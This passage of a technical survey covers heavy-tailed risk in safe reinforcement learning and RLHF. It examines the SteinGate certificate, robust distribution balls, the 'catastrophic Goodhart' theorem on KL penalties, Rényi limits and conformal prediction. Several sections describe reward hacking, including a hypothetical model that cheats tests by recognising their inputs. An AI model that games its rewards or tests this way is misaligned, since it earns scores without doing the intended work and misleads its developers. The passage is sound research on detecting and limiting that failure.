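$$\tilde C = \min(C/d,\ 1)$$

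Every run that reaches or exceeds the limit counts as 1, and many runs may have a cost of exactly zero. The reference therefore has three parts: a probability $a_0^*$ of zero cost, a probability $a_1^*$ of reaching the limit, and a smooth curve in between. The default curve is the Beta(2,5) distribution. Its average is 2/7, or about 7 when the limit is 25, and 11% of its probability is above half the limit.

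The designer chooses this reference as a specification, not as an estimate of what a good policy will do. If the task makes the reference unattainable, the learner stays in cost-reduction mode. Chemingui and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the reference is too strict.

For the two end points, SteinGate adds the shortfall in zero-cost runs to the excess of runs at the limit:

$$D_{\text{ends}} = \max(a_0^*-a_0,\,0)+\max(a_1-a_1^*,\,0)$$

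where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the observed shares. Having more zero-cost runs or fewer violations than the reference carries no penalty.

For the costs in between, it uses a method that Charles Stein introduced in 1972. Let $p$ be the reference density and $s = p'/p$ its score. For any smooth function $f$ for which $pf$ vanishes at both ends,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[f'(c)+s(c)f(c)\right] = \int_0^1 (pf)'\,dc = 0$$

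If the average over the observed costs differs from zero by more than sampling error, the costs do not follow the reference. For Beta(2,5), the score is $1/c - 4/(1-c)$. Choosing $f = c(1-c)$ turns the expression into $2 - 7c$, which averages zero exactly when the mean cost is 2/7. Other functions check features other than the mean. The Stein discrepancy is the largest average over all functions $f$ up to a given size. SteinGate computes a version of it from pairs of observed costs, without estimating their density.

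The discrepancy then bounds the risk. Let $h$ be a function that rises from 0 to 1 with cost, such as a smooth step, and let $q$ be the true distribution of costs. The proof finds a function $f_h$ for which

$$f_h' + s f_h = h - \mathbb{E}_p[h]$$

Averaging both sides over $q$ gives the difference between the policy's risk and the reference's risk. If $f_h$ has size at most $B$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h] \le \mathbb{E}_p[h] + B \times \text{discrepancy}$$

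With the end points included, the certificate is

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h] + \lambda\left(D_{\text{ends}} + w D_{\text{int}}\right)$$

where $w$ is the share of costs strictly between the end points and $D_{\text{int}}$ is their discrepancy from the curve. The learner may seek reward only if $U$ is at most a risk budget $\varepsilon$, which is 0.10 in the experiments.

### The assumptions behind SteinGate's bound

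$U$ is an upper bound on the risk only if $\lambda$ is at least 1 and at least $B$. For Beta(2,5), 2.65 is sufficient according to the paper's formula. The experiments use a weight of 1 for the end points but only 0.10 for the costs in between. They also square the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The bound therefore does not apply to the settings tested.

By a further theorem, a policy update keeps the risk within the budget with high probability if the runs are independent, the policy change is small and $\lambda$ is large enough. The required $\lambda$ is the possible error from the policy change divided by a lower confidence limit on the discrepancy. Oddly, a policy that matches the reference perfectly therefore needs an infinite $\lambda$.

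With 16 runs and 90% confidence, the lower limit is zero unless the measured discrepancy exceeds 0.77. But if $\lambda$ is at least 1, the learner may seek reward only when the discrepancy is at most 0.10, so the theorem covers none of the reward-seeking updates at that sample size. Covering any of them would take at least 950 runs per update.

The published settings describe $h$ by the numbers 0.5 and 0.02. If these are the midpoint and width of the step, the Beta(2,5) reference itself has a risk of about 0.11, above the budget of 0.10, and $U$ can never permit a reward-seeking update. All such updates would then depend on an override in the algorithm. The override replaces $U$ with the average observed risk when almost no run reaches the limit and that average is no higher than the reference's risk.

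Cutting costs off at the limit lets the method work even if costs have an infinite mean, because the numbers it analyses then lie between 0 and 1. It also makes a run that costs 26 indistinguishable from one that costs 26 million, so the certificate bounds how often runs exceed the limit but not by how much.

### SteinGate's results

Chemingui and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the share of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward in those runs. Saute and Simmer add the remaining cost allowance to the state.

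| Method | Point robot, goal | Car, goal | Point robot, circle | Car, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%, 19.2 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 57.8%, 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8%, 3.7 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.5%, 15.6 |
| Saute | 56.3%, 14.3 | 57.5%, 17.5 | 99.2%, 41.3 | 99.8%, 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8%, 12.3 | 69.8%, 15.6 | 91.5%, 40.8 | 97.7%, 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%, 9.8 | 99.8%, 12.7 | 99.2%, 46.2 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

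SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned much more reward on the goal tasks. It stayed safe with 8, 16 or 32 runs per update, though its results varied more with 8. A stricter reference, Beta(1,10), lowered the reward but hardly changed the cost. When the researchers tightened the limit to 10, the average cost stayed close to the limit, with slight violations.

These are good results for a practical rule, but they are not evidence for the certificate because of the gaps in the proof. The shares in the table also don't measure how costly the remaining violations were.

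### How the choice of distribution ball changes the worst case

A designer who distrusts a fitted tail can instead limit the worst CVaR over all distributions within some distance of the fitted one, a set called a ball. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, shows that the type of distance can matter more than the shape of the fitted tail.

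The simplest Wasserstein ball uses the earlier limit that the probability moved times the distance moved can total at most $\delta$. The worst change raises the costs of the highest-cost fraction $\beta$ of cases by $\delta/\beta$, which adds $\delta/\beta$ to the CVaR. The table uses $\delta = 0.01$.

| Worst fraction | Gaussian CVaR | Worst in the ball | Pareto CVaR, index 3 | Worst in the ball |
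|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 13.4 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 104 | 32 | 132 |

In the far tail, the ball contributes much more to the worst-case risk than the original model does. Deo measures this effect by the ratio of the logarithms of the worst-case and original risks. For power-law tails, the ratio tends to a finite number above 1, which is 3 in this Pareto example. For lighter tails, it tends to infinity, so the ball distorts the risk most when the original model has light tails.

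Other balls limit how much the probability of each event can change. The chi-squared divergence, for example, limits the average squared change in relative probability. If this average is at most $\delta$, the probability of a rare event can rise from $q$ to about $\sqrt{\delta q}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a one-in-a-million event can become a one-in-10,000 event. Changes of this size can halve the index of a Pareto tail. If the original index is 3, averaging over a worst fraction 100 times smaller multiplies the true CVaR by 4.6 and the worst-case CVaR by about 22. If the original index is 2 or less, the worst-case CVaR is infinite for every $\delta$ above zero. For Gaussian losses, the worst-case CVaR far in the tail is only about 1.4 times the true CVaR. KL divergence, the usual measure for language models, permits even fatter tails than chi-squared does.

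Deo fixes this by building the ball in two steps. The designer first estimates the tail at a level with enough data, perhaps the worst 1%, and extends it using extreme value theory. The designer then measures distance with a divergence that grows faster than any power of the change in probability, which excludes distributions with fatter tails than the extended one. Deo proves that the worst-case risk then grows at the same rate as the true risk, in the sense that their ratio tends to 1 when tails are light. For fat tails, the proof covers only the ratio of their logarithms, so the worst-case risk could still always be twice the true risk.

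In tests on Danish fire losses and stock returns, this ball gave much less inflated estimates than the standard ones without understating the risk. Its guarantee depends on estimating the tail index consistently from losses with a fixed distribution, but a learner that keeps changing its policy also keeps changing that distribution. If the estimated tail is too thin, the ball excludes the true distribution.

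### When risk aversion equals robustness

CVaR can itself be written as a worst case over a ball:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \sup\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] : Q \text{ multiplies no probability by more than } 1/\beta\right\}$$

Suppose a designer thinks a road is dry with probability 90%, wet with probability 9% and icy with probability 1%, and that the expected costs are 1, 5 and 100. The average cost is 2.35. The CVaR for the worst 10% is the average over the wet and icy cases, which is 14.5. An adversary who can multiply any probability by up to 10 would make the road wet 90% of the time and icy 10%, which also gives an average cost of 14.5.

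*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) extends this to whole decision problems. The designer specifies a probability distribution over transition models, and at each step the learner applies a risk measure to the expected future cost under the different models. Queeney and Benosman prove that, for coherent distortion risk measures, optimising the measure is equivalent to optimising for the worst distribution over models in a certain set. These measures, which include CVaR and the ordinary average, weight outcomes by rank and give bad outcomes at least as much weight as good ones.

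The learner can therefore sample a few models, sort them by predicted cost and give more weight to the worst, without needing to train an adversary. In simulated control tasks, policies trained this way on data from a single environment stayed safe across a range of altered test conditions.

The adversary can only reweight models that the designer included. If the designer gives ice zero probability, no choice of risk measure will prepare the learner for it. The method also averages over the chance events within each model. Even in a perfectly known environment, a one-in-a-million crash affects only the average cost, so the method can still favor a policy with a low average cost and rare disasters unless the designer also applies CVaR to the distribution of total cost across runs.

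The single-step equality can hold even when costs are unbounded. For CVaR, a finite mean is enough. Boundedness matters when the learner applies the equation repeatedly to find long-run values. Queeney and Benosman prove that the update is a contraction but, as with the robust Bellman equation, this ensures convergence only if the largest initial error is finite, which bounded expected costs guarantee. Individual costs may still be fat-tailed if their averages have a common bound across all states and actions, but a sample-based learner must then estimate those averages from fat-tailed data.

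## Training a language model against a reward model with heavy-tailed errors

A reward model may mistakenly give a language model's answer an extremely high score, and training then pushes the language model towards such answers. Blackout costs and trading losses, by contrast, are real, so a learner should avoid them. Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. If scores are heavy-tailed, this limit does not cap how much errors can inflate the average score.

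### The KL penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy and says that training against it needs some form of regularization, which pulls the model back towards its starting point.

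The usual choice is a KL penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi$ the trained one and $U$ the reward model's score, training seeks the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the base model writes a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and the trained model writes only answers of that kind, in the same relative proportions, the KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

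The penalty is meant to keep the trained model's answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues ask whether this works when the score $U = V + X$ is the true utility $V$ plus an error $X$ that can be very large.

### Raising the average score at almost no KL cost

The central theorem is that if the scores of the base model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean $\mu$, there is another distribution of scores whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original is as close to zero as we like. The proof constructs this distribution by moving a little probability far into the tail.

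Let $c$ be a positive number, $t$ a threshold larger than $c$, and $q = P(U > t)$ under the base model. We rescale the base model's probabilities so that the total above $t$ changes from $q$ to $c/t$ and the rest add up to $1 - c/t$. Scores above $t$ then contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the new mean. The remaining scores contribute $(1-c/t)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \le t]$, which tends to the base mean $\mu$ as $t$ grows. For large $t$, the new mean is therefore at least about $\mu + c$.

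The KL divergence has one term for each part:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{q} + \left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-q}$$

Because the mean is finite, $q$ is below $c/t$ for large $t$, which makes the second term negative. Since $c/t$ is less than 1, the first term is less than $(c/t)\ln(1/q)$. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so for any $a > 0$ there are arbitrarily large thresholds $t$ with $q > e^{-at}$. At such a threshold, $\ln(1/q) < at$ and the KL divergence is below $ac$. For any $c$, we can therefore bring the divergence as close to zero as we like by choosing a small enough $a$.

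Take a Pareto distribution with index 3 and minimum 1, whose mean is 1.5. A score exceeds 10,000 with probability $10^{-12}$, and scores above that level average 15,000. If the trained model raises the probability to 0.001, the mean becomes $0.999 \times 1.5 + 0.001 \times 15{,}000$, or about 16.5. The KL divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02$$

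The chi-squared divergence is about $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or a million. The table repeats the calculation with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Probability above it, base model | Probability above it, trained model | New mean | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 | $10^6$ |
| 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 16.5 | 0.00029 | $10^8$ |
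| 100 million | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 16.5 | 0.0000038 | $10^{10}$ |

The KL divergence falls from row to row because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the trained model's answers. The ratio becomes enormous, but its logarithm grows slowly and applies to fewer and fewer answers.

### Why a light tail prevents this

For a light-tailed score, a small KL divergence does limit the mean. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any $s > 0$,

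$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] \le \frac{1}{s}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{sU}\right]\right)$$

The inequality holds because the KL divergence from $P$ to the distribution proportional to $Q e^{sU}$ can't be negative. If $U$ is light-tailed under $Q$, the average of $e^{sU}$ is finite for some $s > 0$, so the mean of $U$ under $P$ has a finite upper bound. As the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ shrinks toward zero, choosing a smaller $s$ brings this bound down to the mean under $Q$. If $U$ is heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every $s > 0$ and the inequality gives no bound.

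A Gaussian score with variance $\sigma^2$ can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. If the variance is 0.75, as in the Pareto example, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 0.17. A rise of 15 would need a KL divergence of at least 150.

### From distributions to trained models

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a language model can carry out this reweighting. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some choice of next-token probabilities, and the divergences at each token add up to the divergence between the distributions of texts.

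If true utility is light-tailed, its average cannot rise much at a small KL divergence, so the increase in score must come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. The trained model in the 10,000 row behaves exactly like the base model in 99.9% of its answers, but the other 0.1% could be gibberish.

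In theory, a stronger penalty does not help, because the penalised objective has no maximum for any $\beta$ when the score is heavy-tailed. For example, with $\beta = 1{,}000$, raising the probability of scores above 100 million to $10^{-5}$ brings the mean score to about 1,500, with a penalty of only 0.43.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Many other policies also have very high scores, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow during training, and possibly true utility too. They are more worried when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust $\beta$ to hold it at a target. Suppose training can change the quality of ordinary answers, how often the model exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average score is high, giving up some quality leaves more of the permitted KL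 divergence for larger errors, which raise the score further.

Training may also fail to find answers with extreme scores. If a model initially produces an answer scoring above 10,000 once in $10^{12}$ answers, it will almost certainly never produce one in a training run of 10 million, so there will be nothing to reinforce. Training is more likely to reach such answers if a series of small changes leads to them, each raising the score.

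Kwa and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, treating a reward model's score as the true utility and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. The penalty adjusted automatically to move the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, "the" dominated the answers and the score passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings, and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

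### Robust decisions with KL balls

The same theorem applies to a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set contains every model within some KL divergence limit of a nominal one. If the cost is heavy-tailed under the nominal model, its worst-case expected value is infinite for any limit above zero. The learner then cannot rank policies that risk such costs, as with CVaR when the mean is infinite.

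Reversing the divergence so that it averages over the nominal model makes the problem worse. Moving 1% of the probability to a single outcome then gives a divergence of at most $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, however bad that outcome is, so even a light-tailed nominal model gives no protection.

If costs lie between 0 and $B$, a KL ball does limit the increase in expected cost, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $B\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For a ball of radius 0.02, this limit is a tenth of $B$, which is useful when $B$ is 10 but much less useful when $B$ is 10 million.

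### Independence and the direction of the errors

The results so far do not depend on how error and utility are related, but Kwa and colleagues assume the two are independent when they show that light-tailed errors lead to good outcomes. They prove that if both are light-tailed and true utility has no maximum, the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

For example, if utility and error are Gaussian with variances 4 and 1, the best policy raises average utility by $4/\beta$ and average error by $1/\beta$, so four-fifths of the gain in score comes from higher utility.

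The theorem is stated for all light-tailed errors, but its proof requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1. A policy that writes only answers whose error exceeds $t$ raises the average score by $t$ and has a KL divergence of $t$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the gain exceeds the KL penalty of $\beta t$ by an amount that grows with $t$, so no best policy exists and the score can rise without limit while utility doesn't improve.

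Two more theorems describe a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only answers that score above a steadily rising threshold. Both again assume that error and utility are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with utility's, the average utility of the surviving answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and utility has no maximum, average utility grows without limit.

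In a numerical test, Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 random pairs of utility and error and kept the pair with the highest sum, repeating this 100 times. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With Gaussian errors, the utility of the kept pair rose steadily with the number of draws. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first and then declined, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 draws. With Lévy errors, it never rose noticeably.

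In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same kind of selection by examining how the measure correlates with the goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, the average goal among options scoring above any threshold of 1 or more is 0.9. Raising the threshold further does no harm and no good. If the error is Pareto with index 2.5 and minimum 0.01, stricter selection undoes its own success:

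| Options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Score above 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Score above 2 | 0.64 |
| Score above 10 | 0.52 |

A score of 10 requires an error of at least 9, whatever the goal value is. A Pareto tail is nearly flat that far out, so a goal value of 0 is almost as likely to produce that score as a goal value of 1.

A heavy-tailed error can be harmless if the goal has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both follow power laws and the error has the lighter tail, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers tends to 1. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under strong selection. In one of their examples, the correlation became negative only when they kept fewer than about one option in four million.

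If the error is not independent of the goal, the outcome can be far worse than the starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the samples that pass it come increasingly from the region with the thickest tail, and their average goal value falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at each value of the goal would not reveal this problem.

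Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two cases in which goal and error depend on each other. In the first, they are jointly Gaussian with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For high thresholds $m$, the average goal is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $M$ is the measure. They assume that the goal varies more than the error. The fraction is then always positive, so the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure among top scorers fades. They call this outcome benign.

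Without the condition on the variances, the goal can fall without limit as the threshold rises. This happens with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, where the fraction is $-0.25$. In RLHF with the same figures, the policy with the highest score at a KL divergence of 1 raises the average score by 2 but lowers average utility by 0.5. Light tails therefore limit how much utility can change at a given KL divergence, but they do not ensure that it increases.

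In the second case, the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the error has a Pareto tail, but large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, roughly as $(\eta/m)^{\alpha}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest error and $\alpha$ is the error's tail index. At a threshold of $10\eta$, the formula gives 0.01 for an index of 2 and 0.001 for an index of 3. The lighter tail, with index 3, lowers the average goal further because, in this construction, large errors occur only when the goal is even closer to zero. This is one specially built example, but it shows that a lighter error tail does not always make optimisation safer.

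Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about weaker assumptions. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. They say average utility among the top scorers tends to 0. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because within that range the highest scores tend to come with the highest utility. The average is still bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if error and utility were independent.

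### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and plotted the Hill estimator.

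| Reward model and texts | Result |
|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | close to normal |
| Starling, random tokens | heavier than normal; could be light- or heavy-tailed |
| Starling, texts by Llama | close to normal, skewed towards low scores; no sign of a heavy tail |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill plot was near 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated for lower ones. If the plot shows the reciprocal of the tail index, as is common, the index would be 5. But a sample from an ordinary exponential distribution gives about the same value for its top 1 to 2%. The texts written by Llama are also more relevant to RLHF than random tokens are, because nobody starts training from a model that produces them.

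Sampling reveals little about the far tail. A kind of text that never appears in 16,000 samples could still have a probability of up to about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. The policies in the Pareto example exploit scores with probabilities of 0.0001% or less.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring texts by repeatedly changing tokens to raise the score, a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best text they found scored only 2.24, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35. The same divergence would be enough to keep only the best of every 630,000 answers.

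The paper reports that policy's gain in average score as 0.0257, but its formula, $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329)$, gives 0.019. The reported figure is correct if Llama's average score is −0.3329, so the formula probably contains a sign error. Either gain is very small for such a large divergence, so the search did not find the kind of text that the theorem requires.

This is decent evidence that the two models, both from 2024 or earlier, had light-tailed scores on ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence about newer models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The score can also be light-tailed when utility and error are both heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

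Light-tailed errors don't explain why training hard against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that the features that wrongly raise an answer's score also make the answer bad. If so, measuring the tail would not be enough to show that training is safe.

The KL penalty can be useful even when it provides no guarantee. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without it. The policy did much better with the penalty when trained against an ordinary reward model, but did better without it when the reward model had been further trained to give cautious scores. Correcting the reward model's errors can therefore be an alternative to restricting the policy.

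### Limits that react to large probability ratios

A limit on chi-squared divergence closes the gap that the theorem exploits, provided the score has a finite variance $\sigma^2$ under the base model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}$$

In the Pareto example, a rise of 15 needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whichever answers the policy favours.

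Rényi divergence extends this to a whole family of limits. For an order $\nu$ above 1,

$$D_\nu(\pi\|\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\nu-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\nu}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, and it approaches the KL divergence as the order falls to 1. Higher orders are more sensitive to a few very large probability ratios between the trained model and the base model. By Hölder's inequality, limiting the divergence of order $\nu > 1$ keeps the trained model's average score finite if the base model's scores have a finite moment of order $\nu/(\nu-1)$.

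| Limit | Sufficient condition on the base model's scores | Pareto tails covered |
|---|---|---|
| KL | light upper tail | none |
| Rényi, order 1.2 | finite sixth moment | index above 6 |
| Rényi, order 2 (chi-squared) | finite variance | index above 2 |
| Rényi, order 10 | finite moment of order 1.11 | index above 1.11 |
| Rényi, infinite order | finite mean | index above 1 |

The constraint in the last row limits the largest probability ratio, as the worst-case form of CVaR does. For a Pareto tail with an index below the figure in the table, the mean again rises without limit as probability shifts into the tail.

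Zhang and colleagues prove a different bound for their class of tails, which fall at least as fast as $2e^{-(t/C)^\theta}$ and so exclude the Pareto distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le C\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\nu(\pi\|\pi_0) + K\right]^{1/\theta} + 2\right)$$

where $C$ measures the scale of the scores around their mean and $K$ depends on $\nu$ and $\theta$. For large divergences it grows only as a power of $D_\nu$, whereas the chi-squared bound grows exponentially in $D_2$. For small ones it is loose. With $\theta = 1/2$ and order 2, it allows a rise of at least $8.9C$ even when the two policies are identical. The chi-squared bound correctly falls to zero in that case.

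Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. Under a KL limit, the policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Under a Rényi limit, the factor is proportional to

$$\max(U - \tau,\ 0)^{1/(\nu-1)}$$

for some cutoff $\tau$. With a cutoff of zero, an answer scoring 1,000 gets 100 times the factor of one scoring 10 at order 2, and 1.7 times at order 10. Under an exponential rule that divides scores by 10, it would get $e^{99}$ times as much.

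The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, against an even smaller reward model. To make the scores heavy-tailed, they raised each score's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but at the 8th power a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They used a stronger reward model, which they call the gold reward, to score the results but not for training.

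With the KL penalty and these amplified scores, the training score generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of amplifying them produced the same pattern.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of divergence, because Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ at every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty for any given policy. A KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might also have delayed the collapse. The gold reward is also a learned model, so the test did not measure whether people preferred the answers.

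In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unamplified and trained a policy to attack a reward model using token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. This shows that optimisation can find extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires scores to be heavy-tailed under the base model, which this experiment does not establish.

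A limit on Rényi divergence restricts real improvements as well as gains that come from reward errors. If a base model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, raising its success rate to 10% produces a KL divergence of 1.06 and a chi-squared divergence of 10,000 from the base model. These figures match the first row of the earlier table because a divergence depends on the probabilities of the answers, not on whether the reward model scores them correctly.

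Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, limits the divergence in another way, since it cannot reach answers that the base model almost never writes. In the Pareto example, the best of 65,536 answers scores about 55 on average, at a KL divergence of about 10.1. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for their class of tails. But Kwa and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling in their numerical test, and true utility still declined when errors were heavy-tailed. Keeping the score from rising without limit is therefore easier than ensuring that the chosen answers are good.

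### Bounded scores

The theorem never applies exactly to language models because their scores always have a maximum, but a huge maximum gives little protection. The model that learned to repeat "the" could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which limited its score, but only to a maximum above a billion. At a KL divergence of 0.5, Pinsker's inequality allows the average score to rise by as much as half the range of possible scores.

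Developers can choose a smaller range by clipping each score. With scores between −1 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average by at most 0.2. The bound has to apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing the average score through a bounded function does not help, because a policy that exploits rare, enormous errors can still push the function's output close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence.

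Some training uses pass/fail rewards, such as a reward for writing a program that passes its tests. Lambert treats this as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The score is 0 or 1, so no single error can be very large, but the model can still exploit a flaw in the test.

Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts the base model writes a program that merely recognises the test inputs, and that it otherwise attempts the task honestly. A KL limit of 1 lets the trained model cheat about 16% of the time. At a KL divergence of 9.2, it can cheat every time and receive full marks for programs that do nothing useful. This failure does not depend on the theorem about heavy tails. It is known as reward hacking, which means that the model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

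Clipping can also remove information the learner needs. Kwa and colleagues cite Atari games as a case where changing the reward does no harm, since researchers often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 when training programs on them. Their counterexample is a program that trades shares. Its profits and losses are heavy-tailed because the market is, not because of measurement errors. If losses are clipped at 1,000 dollars, the program receives the same penalty for losing 10 million dollars as for losing 1,000.

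## Safety certificates from samples, with no assumption about the tail

The designer of a share-trading program may have to keep large losses in the data without knowing how fat their tail is. The designer can still use past losses to calculate an upper bound on how often a new loss will exceed a given level, because the calculation depends only on the order of the losses, not their size.

Suppose a drone has recorded 99 independent gusts from one continuous distribution. The next gust is as likely as any other to be the largest of the 100, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1%. This holds for Gaussian gusts and for gusts with an infinite mean, because it depends only on their ranks. Changing the largest recorded gust from 5 to 5 million would raise the sample average by about 50,000 but leave the ranks unchanged. The sample gives no such guarantee about the distribution's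 mean, because, as in the bandit problem, a value too rare to appear in the sample can change that mean by any amount.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies this argument to any score that measures how badly a run or a prediction went. In the corridor, the score could be the drone's greatest distance from the centre line during a run. The designer collects scores $R_1,\dots,R_n$ from $n$ calibration runs and wants a threshold that the next score $R$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$.

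The scores must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent scores from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the rank of $R$ among all $n+1$ scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. Let $R_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at most $R_{(k)}$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or less, so

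$$P(R \le R_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The smallest $k$ that makes this at least $1-\alpha$ is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 runs and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-largest score.

With too few runs, $k$ exceeds $n$ and no calibration score is large enough. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, add an infinite score to the list, so the threshold is then infinite. This happens when $(n+1)(1-\alpha) > n$, which rearranges to

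$$n < \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

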